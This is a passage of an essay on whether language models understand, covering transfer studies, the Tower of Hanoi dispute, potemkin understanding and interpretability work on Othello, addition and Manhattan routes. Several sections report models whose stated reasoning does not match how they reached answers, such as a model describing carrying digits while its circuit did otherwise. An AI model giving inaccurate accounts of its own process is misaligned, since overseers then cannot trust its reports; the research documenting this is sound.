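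John McPeck argued against this in the 1980s. He said that thinking is always about something, and that what counts as a good reason in history may not count as one in chemistry. Someone who is good at thinking about medieval charters may be bad at diagnosing engine faults. Williams objects instead that people who teach reasoning as a set of general procedures have too narrow an idea of it, modelled on step-by-step argument, though she doesn't deny that reasoning matters.

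Part of this dispute is about how well teaching works. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Philip Abrami and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 results from experiments that used standardised tests of critical thinking. On average, teaching raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a group of 100 up about 12 places. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all seemed to help. The result for discussion seems to fit Melser's view that thinking begins in talking with other people, but it is evidence only that discussion improves thinking.

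The tests in these experiments were often similar to what the students had practised. When researchers look for effects on very different tasks, they usually find little. Owen, who had tested the patient in the scanner, also studied computerised brain training with colleagues in *Putting brain training to the test* (2010). For six weeks, 11,430 people practised online tasks meant to improve reasoning, memory and other abilities. They got better at every task they practised, but not at other tests of the same abilities. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of training in working memory, music, chess and video games. Once they allowed for placebo effects and publication bias, the average benefit for distant tasks was zero.

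Practising chess or a memory game is not much like learning to assess reasons, so this gives McPeck only limited support. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett ran a fairer test in *The effects of graduate training on reasoning* (1988). They gave graduate students problems about everyday life that called for statistical reasoning, such as judging whether a small sample could be misleading. After two years, psychology students had improved by about 70%, while chemistry students had hardly improved. The psychology students had learned about samples and control groups in one subject and could apply the ideas outside it. Those ideas were more general than McPeck's argument suggests, but they were still a particular set of ideas, and studying a demanding science was not enough to learn them.

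Long periods of schooling may have broader effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises a person's IQ by one to five points. This is evidence that general reasoning is not fixed. It is less clear that school trains a single skill of thinking, because IQ tests combine many tasks, and a pupil who improves at several of them separately will also score higher.

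These findings fit Carlotta Pavese's view that mathematical reasoning is a skill but reasoning in general is not. People can learn to do long division, or to ask whether a sample is large enough, and can show others that they have learned it. But nobody has found a short course that makes people better at thinking about everything, and children can think without taking one.

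## What tests and real work show about language models

An arithmetic exam works fairly well for people because a pupil who passes can usually do much that wasn't on the exam. Researchers test language models in much the same way, with fixed sets of questions called benchmarks, often taken from human exams. It is less clear that a model with a high score can do what a person with that score could, or that a model with a low score can't.

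### Right and wrong answers for the wrong reasons

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares results from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it was probably no harder, but the models did worse on it. One explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 questions but not the 2025 ones.

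A model can also respond to a surface cue that normally accompanies the right answer, as the horse Hans did. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Someone who has only memorised the usual answer will say that the metal and the feathers weigh the same, even if the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers.

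Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by controlling what a model is trained on. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on sentences where the verb came right beside its subject. The models still chose the correct verb in new sentences where many words separated the two, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". They can't have memorised such sentences, and matching the verb to the nearest noun would have given "is". Researchers outside the large companies can't control a leading model's training in this way, so most tests of those models leave more room for doubt.

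Low scores can mislead too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules that have exceptions, at first reported that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of 11 such questions right when set to reason briefly. The researchers later found that none of their programs reproduced this result. When they ran the 11 questions again, the model got all of them right. They withdrew the original figure, which they said was probably caused by a fault in the testing software.

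### The tower and the river

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles instead of exams to test models because they could make a puzzle steadily harder without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

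The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy declined as the researchers added disks to the tower, then began to collapse to almost nothing at about 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models started to write less before answering, although they were well under their length limit. They did no better when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle and they only had to carry it out.

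Another puzzle, River Crossing, involves pairs of actors and agents who share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk tower, but in River Crossing it went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

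Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the models ran short of space or stopped early to avoid doing so. At about 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk tower needs some 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the researchers allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics.

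Lawsen was right that some of the boat puzzles were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, along with towers of more than 12 disks. His argument that models ran out of space is much weaker. By his own figures, the limit matters only at 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before 9. An 8-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around the 40th of its 255 moves. If a model stops early to save space, the moves it has listed should still be correct.

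Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and struggled with as few as 4. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

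A better explanation for the tower is that small slips add up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting T tokens right in a row is

pᵀ

The chance of getting all 2,550 tokens of an 8-disk solution right is about 77% if p is 0.9999, but only 8% if p is 0.999. A model with a very low error rate per token will therefore seem to fail suddenly as solutions get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that errors accumulate in this way on a ten-disk tower, with the disk labels shuffled so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed even when they made it always choose its most probable token. That removes chance from the choice of tokens, but the model could still give a wrong token the highest probability at scattered points.

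Suppose a woman explains that to move eight disks you first move the top seven out of the way, then move the largest, then put the seven back on top of it. If she loses her place at the 40th move, we would say that she understands the puzzle but has trouble keeping track of her moves. The models did no better when they were given a procedure, which suggests that they had a similar problem, because it means they had trouble carrying out a method, not finding one. Their collapse is therefore good evidence that they were unreliable over long sequences, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand the puzzle. Lawsen's programs are weak evidence that they did understand it, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are widely available online. A better test would change the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs.

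Solution length can't explain why models mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This failure was the best evidence Shojaee and colleagues had. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size they had used for three pairs, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled only with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The failure with three pairs seems to have been a weakness of particular models, all of which newer ones have since replaced.

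### Defining a word and using it

The tower tests one ability repeatedly. Other researchers have compared abilities that usually go together in people, such as defining a word and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question exposes the mistake.

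To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into correct and incorrect ones. The right interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

for every f in Fₕ, if f agrees with f* on S, then f = f*.

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly must then have the concept, if their interpretation is one a person might have. Wittgenstein's pupil writes 1004 after 1000, but real pupils don't interpret "+2" that way, so teachers can stop testing long before 1000. A language model's interpretations may not be limited to those a person might have. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

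Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It also got roughly 28% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong (an error score of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o, for instance, accurately explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a verse in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

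It is hard to imagine a person doing that, but people may share some of the models' other failures. To test psychological biases, the experiment had models judge posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, with behavioural scientists deciding the correct answers. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of those posts. Mancoridis and colleagues examined the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them, but they didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Definitions are also easy to learn by rote, as Anna's son learned that faulty wiring had burned down the house. The experiment shows that a good definition from a model is poor evidence that it can use the concept, but it doesn't establish how unusual it is to be able to define a concept without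 being able to use it.

In a second test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged what it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied the concepts about as often as most of the other models, so consistency does not guarantee that a model applies concepts correctly.

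All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't show how often current models misapply concepts they define. Newer models have also had gaps. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on questions involving illusions of quantity but 73% on those that depended on an unstated physical fact. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode on, scored 47% on questions about negation and exceptions, while the small and much older GPT-4o Mini scored 73%. The scores move in steps of about seven points, so small differences mean little, but the 26-point gap between the two GPT models is large. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 now have successors.

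### When the rule is in the question

A model that misapplies a concept may have learned the wrong rule. Researchers can exclude this explanation by stating the rule in the question and checking whether the model follows it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one version of the prompt, they also told it to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and change to no at the first negative number. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

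They also gave models a procedure for adding two numbers column by column from the right, and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. By itself, this resembles the tower, because the procedure stays the same while longer sums leave more chances for a slip.

With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct sums, but its written steps followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of them. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it dropped the last digit of each number at every step, as instructed, but wrote another 0 in the answer each time. Those steps lead to 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. This suggests that it didn't get the answer from the steps it wrote down.

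The model can add five-digit numbers fairly well but can't apply this rule for adding them, which its correct answers concealed. In people, the two abilities are closely linked, so a child who got the carrying wrong at every step would also get the wrong sum. The model had nobody to copy from, so it presumably adds some other way, which only an inspection of its internal workings could identify.

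Other results in the study show a similar separation. The researchers gave models school problems, such as working out the daily income of a hen-keeper who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Models had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then use their own formula on a new story with the same structure. Two versions of Qwen3 scored 92% and 90% on the new stories when asked directly, but 87% and 72% when they had to use their own formulas. With numbers as long as 13 digits, the better model's score fell to 44%, although it still wrote the right formula nearly as often as before.

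Some of the models' errors on long sums may come from losing track of which digits belong in the same column, rather than from failing to understand a rule. The researchers trained a small model on sums of up to 20 digits, and it got no sums of 23 or 24 digits right. When they gave it a way to keep track of the columns, it got 34% of those sums right.

Barman and colleagues connect their results with Kripke's problem and argue that success on a benchmark can't establish that a model has learned the intended rule. That is true, but success on a test can't establish this about a person either. The researchers acknowledge that other speakers' corrections hold a person to a rule, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of right answers. But a tester could also correct the model's first mistake, as a teacher would, and see whether it applies the correction to the next sum.

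The study tested ten openly available models, none of them close to the best of 2026, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what current reasoning models can do. But they show that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model followed the method it was given, which is a reason to check the steps in newer models' answers too.

### Explaining and succeeding

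Explaining why something works and making it work also tend to go together, though less closely. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 two engineering jobs and recorded whether its changes helped and whether its explanations were right. He also ran GPT-5.2 as a check.

In the first job, the model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into instructions for the machine. It had only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, it proposed a change meant to reduce cache misses, which happen when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed.

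In the second job, the model adjusted the settings used to train a small neural network to recognise pictures, and could watch the training closely. This time its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time. It once correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the process unstable, but after it applied a standard remedy, the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

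These percentages are less reliable than they look. An explanation counted as right if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted, which can happen by chance. When Chacón Sartori varied how much of its own history the model could see, average success on the compiler job never exceeded 33%, far below 72%, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Human engineers also try changes that don't help, but none did the same jobs for comparison.

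Chacón Sartori concludes that neither success nor a correct explanation is enough for understanding, and that a system's actions must also be based on its explanations. He grants that a doctor may recognise a disease she can't treat, but points out that she knows this and will refer the patient to someone else, whereas the model proposed fixes as confidently as ever. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the model understood nothing. Pat, the ski teacher, presumably understands the stunts he can't do. If the figures are roughly right, the model often understood what was wrong with the training but not how to fix it, and often didn't understand why its changes to the compiler worked.

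### Proofs that nobody had written

In nearly all of these experiments, the testers knew the right answers in advance. In 2026, however, AI systems settled several mathematical questions that nobody had been able to answer. One concerned 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each letter meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of letters. Many results in computer science relied on this hypothesis.

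In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

The systems can't have retrieved these proofs, because none existed. They also couldn't have picked up the answer from somebody nearby, as Hans did, because nobody knew it. A model that merely repeated the research literature would have assumed the hypothesis was true.

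Because a proof checker can confirm when a proof is correct, the systems may have made enormous numbers of attempts and kept whatever passed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes earlier discoveries by programs that combined a language model with an automatic evaluator, and attributes their originality to the guided search, not to the model alone. But blind search would be hopeless. A proof of only 100 steps, with ten possibilities at each, would have 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many for any computer to check. Whatever proposed the steps must have been very good at telling promising ones from useless ones.

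The proof is strong evidence of some of the abilities that make up understanding, because a system that proves a new theorem can work out what follows from what in a case no one has shown it. On Hills's list, this comes closest to drawing a conclusion from a reason, though her list is about explaining facts, not proving them. The proof is weaker evidence that the system could put the central idea in its own words or say what else the idea might be good for. A reader can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the first one was not the clearest explanation available. The systems may well have these other abilities, but we would have to ask them for more than a proof to find out.

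It can also be unclear what did the understanding. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Perhaps no single agent followed the whole argument. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute makes this a less clear example of independent discovery than the work on 3-SAT.

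Even in ordinary work, how people use a model can matter as much as the model itself. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each made a separate diagnosis, and the AI then combined the two. Doctors who worked this way were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

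### Graded as employees

The research group Epoch AI tried six current models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff graded the models' output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

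Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the real tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Fable. Two of the best models available can therefore have almost the same test scores but differ considerably in what they can do, at least by one organisation's standards.

In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also chose their own output over better work by people, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. Ryle's rescuer needed the same ability to pick out what matters in order to recall the right maxim. Someone who can summarise every result in a report but can't say which one should change our minds only partly understands it.

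This doesn't conflict with the evidence from the proofs. In mathematics a system can aim at a stated theorem and use a checker to verify whether it has succeeded, but no program can certify that a researcher has chosen the most important finding. Most people would also fall short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. But a person who had just settled a famous question about 3-SAT would probably be good at identifying the important results in a report on computing. We can't infer that about a machine as confidently.

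### Does uneven ability count as understanding?

If understanding is an ability, we should say that language models understand some topics but not others, and that they understand the same topic to different degrees. Lin takes a similar view. He credits current models with "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. He denies that they have human-like understanding, partly because they have no bodies and don't keep learning while in use. He recommends asking which tasks a system can perform reliably, rather than whether it has a mind.

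Many sceptics would reply that such uneven ability shows there was never any understanding. On this view, someone who understands rhyme can define it, hear it and produce it because she has a single grasp of it. If a model can define rhyme but not produce it, its good definition must have come from something else, such as having seen many definitions. The failure is then a reason to doubt that the model understands even the tasks it does well, just as Kevin's memorised labels were a reason to doubt that his perfect score showed understanding.

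The reply is convincing when the success and the failure concern the same thing. GPT-4o's broken verse is a good reason to doubt that it understood the ABAB rhyme scheme, however well it explained the scheme. An ability-based account can accept this, because writing such a verse is one of the abilities that make up understanding the scheme. But the reply doesn't apply to everything a model does. Trouble picking out a report's key findings doesn't make the 3-SAT proof less of an achievement or suggest that the system copied it.

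People's reasoning is uneven too. They are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models showed the same bias. The models were also less confident about the problems that took people longest. We don't conclude from such mistakes that people can't reason. But unlike with language models, we know roughly where to expect people's mistakes and can allow for them.

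But if we divide topics finely enough, every system understands whatever it gets right. Kevin would understand the vases in front of him, and LOOK-UP would understand falls of exactly two seconds. To avoid this, an ability-based account has to require that a system can deal with new cases of the same kind. That ability is also what most clearly separated Anna from her son. How broad the kind must be is a matter of judgement, for people as well as machines. A system that could rhyme only in English might still understand rhyme, but one that could rhyme only words it had already seen paired would not.

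The unfamiliar pattern of gaps therefore changes what we can infer from a model's success more than it changes what understanding is. When a student proves a hard theorem, we can reasonably assume she can also explain it, spot a flawed version and do long division, because these abilities come together in people. With a language model, we have to test each ability separately, or find out how the model produces its answers and whether it can learn what it can't yet do.

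## What the insides of language models show

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes while it produces an answer, which nobody can do for a brain. But they can't easily tell what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its findings could settle whether a language model understands something on a model-based account of understanding, while on an ability-based account they are evidence of how far the model's abilities extend.

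### Reading, changing and tracing

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest way to investigate activations is probing, in which researchers train a small separate program, a probe, to predict some fact from the activations alone.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter squares all over the board. The researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without showing it a board or the rules. The move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It couldn't have just memorised the games, because a second model did nearly as well when trained without any games that started with a particular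 one of the four possible opening moves. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time.

This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A mechanic can tell from an engine's noise how fast it is turning, but the engine doesn't use the noise to turn. The probe may also be computing much of the board position itself, since the list of moves determines the position and even a scrambled record of the moves contains some information about it. Probes of an untrained copy of the model were still right about three-quarters of the time.

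Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and watching the output. Li and colleagues altered the activations in mid-game until the probe's reading of a single square changed, and then let the model continue. If the model relied on this record of the board, it should choose moves that were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 mistakes about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, which can't have been in the training data.

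These probes were fairly complex, so they may have partly produced the tidy board themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, made this less likely by showing that much simpler probes could read the board if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

A third method traces a circuit, the chain of steps by which a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Because a single unit in such a model often does several unrelated jobs, they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others.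 When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped activate features for Austin.

Tracing can show how information is used, but a circuit found in the copy is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing the original's activations. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are cases where it worked.

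### Adding 36 and 59

In one of these successes, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 for 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths working at the same time. One estimated the sum's rough size, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. It included a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it limited the answer to numbers ending in 5.

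Neither path is enough alone, but together they give the answer without carrying a 1. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5, because the nearest number with the right last digit is then the correct sum.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the model's explanation doesn't match its method. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do the sums themselves without such a guide.

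We could take the answer, the explanation or the circuit as the demonstration of the model's thinking. The answer alone is weak evidence, since it could also come from a table of sums. But the last-digit feature was also active in many other places, including a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where adding 36 to 1959 gave the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Correct answers in such different settings are much better evidence that the model can add than a single correct sum is.

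The explanation does show that the model can describe the method taught in schools. This counts towards understanding addition, since we also expected the man with the long division to be able to explain the steps. But the explanation is false as a report of how the model got 95. People can make the same mistake. A woman who simply remembers that seven eights are 56 may say, if asked, that she added up eights.

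The circuit is the best evidence of how the model did the sum, but the model did nothing to reveal it, unlike the patient in Adrian Owen's scanner who imagined tennis when he asked her to. If a demonstration is something a thinker does, the model's answers are the demonstration, and the circuit helps us see what they demonstrate.

### Finding the way in Manhattan

The Othello model relied on a good internal representation of the board to perform well. Models trained on taxi routes seemed to perform well without a good internal map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for journeys through Manhattan, such as "north, east, north-east". Nearly every turn the models chose was legal.

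Vafa and colleagues point out that this proves little. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will almost always make a legal move, because columns are so rarely full. A better test is whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, when the final destination is also the same. A model trained on random journeys passed this test about half the time, and one trained on shortest routes passed about a tenth of the time. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-journey model's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

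They concluded that the models had no coherent map, which now looks wrong for the random-journey model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could reliably identify the current intersection from that model's activations for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the model's record of the taxi's location to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection. Inserting a random intersection had this effect only 8% of the time.

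The model mostly went wrong by losing track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long journeys the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Many of these mistakes don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns. But in tests, where the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training, 8.5% of journeys included an illegal move.

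Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's signal for the correct intersection after every move, and the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. That is good evidence that the model's map of Manhattan was usable. It is less clear whether the model understands the city's layout, because the researchers were in effect telling it where it was. If a driver could follow her map only when a passenger kept pointing to the right spot, most of us would hesitate to say that she knows her way around, even though her map is good.

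Vafa and colleagues found that the model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, whereas the random-journey model tends to wander. Yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route model's activations. When Vafa and colleagues forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of its journeys that were valid fell from 99% to about two-thirds, and with detours at half the turns it fell to zero. The model that was better at finding short routes therefore had the less accurate map, and the detours revealed this without anyone examining its activations.

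The same thing happened with Othello. Li and colleagues had trained a second model on championship games, and when Vafa and colleagues tested both, the championship model did badly while the one trained on random games did well. The results therefore seem to depend on the kind of training data, not on whether the task is Othello or taxi routes. Random moves may force a model to track positions that experts would never reach. But the random datasets were also far larger, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

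### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. It starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things connect.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It also includes tracking facts that change, as the Othello model does with the board.

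The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model stops relying on memorised cases and uses a procedure that covers them all. The main example is a small network that researchers trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

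Inside, it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it turns through one angle and then the other, and scores each possible answer c by how closely it matches the final position:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over five values of k

Each value of k corresponds to a circle that turns at a different speed. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. With k = 1, its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate them clearly from 13. Faster circles separate neighbours better, but they also give high scores to some wrong answers further away. With k = 2, for example, 69 also scores 0.998, but with k = 1 it scores almost −1. Only 13 scores well on all the circles, so it has the highest total.

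The network thus began as something like LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION. An examiner could detect this change from the network's accuracy on new sums alone, but could detect it earlier by looking inside. The general procedure had formed before accuracy peaked, but memorised answers were still getting in the way, so for a time the network's performance largely hid its competence.

It is less clear that the top tier should be called "understanding". This network can't explain addition, find a mistake in someone else's sum, or add on a loop of any other size. A child who could do only this would seem to have learned a trick. Beckmann and Queloz describe three kinds of internal organisation that could support understanding, but someone who thinks understanding also requires a range of abilities will want to know what each kind enables a system to do.

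### What a doctor needs to know

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that people who use language models can't avoid asking what the models understand. Their main example is a doctor who has consulted a model about a puzzling patient.

1. The doctor must decide whether to trust the model's diagnosis of this patient.
2. It doesn't help her to know that the model multiplies matrices or matches patterns, because it does so whether its answer is excellent or absurd.
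3. Its past scores help only if the past cases were like this one in the ways that matter. Which ways matter depends on the disease, and she consulted the model because she doesn't know what the disease is.
4. She therefore needs to know whether the process behind the answer follows the causes and effects of the disease, or only superficial cues.
5. This is roughly what philosophers have meant by asking whether someone understands. She is asking whether the model understands, whatever word she uses.

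Circuit tracing can sometimes help with the fourth step. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, had become active although it was not mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The researchers warn that one textbook case does not justify relying on a model without a doctor.

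The fifth step is the weakest. The same doctor trusts a thermometer because she knows roughly how it works and over what range it is reliable, and she doesn't wonder whether it understands fever. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a diagnosis depends on many connected facts, so it is much harder to state the range over which a model is reliable. That seems right, and it makes "understands" a convenient word for what she wants to know, but it doesn't show that she needs the word.

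Queloz and Beckmann's second argument is that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that their outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel. This affects what we may infer from a model's successes and failures. With people, we assume that the same grasp of a subject lets them explain it, apply it and spot mistakes in it. Some of a model's mechanisms also duplicate one another. Researchers searched the old model GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, and kept finding different sets with little overlap.

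A model may therefore fail at a task even though it has a mechanism that works. Some models contain a circuit that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether an argument's statements are believable, can outweigh it. A model may also succeed by using an unsound mechanism. A version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones depended on the actors' names. Models may also use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to perform it, as they seem to in the addition case, so we can no longer infer from success at one that a model can do the other. This could be why some models defined concepts correctly but misapplied them.

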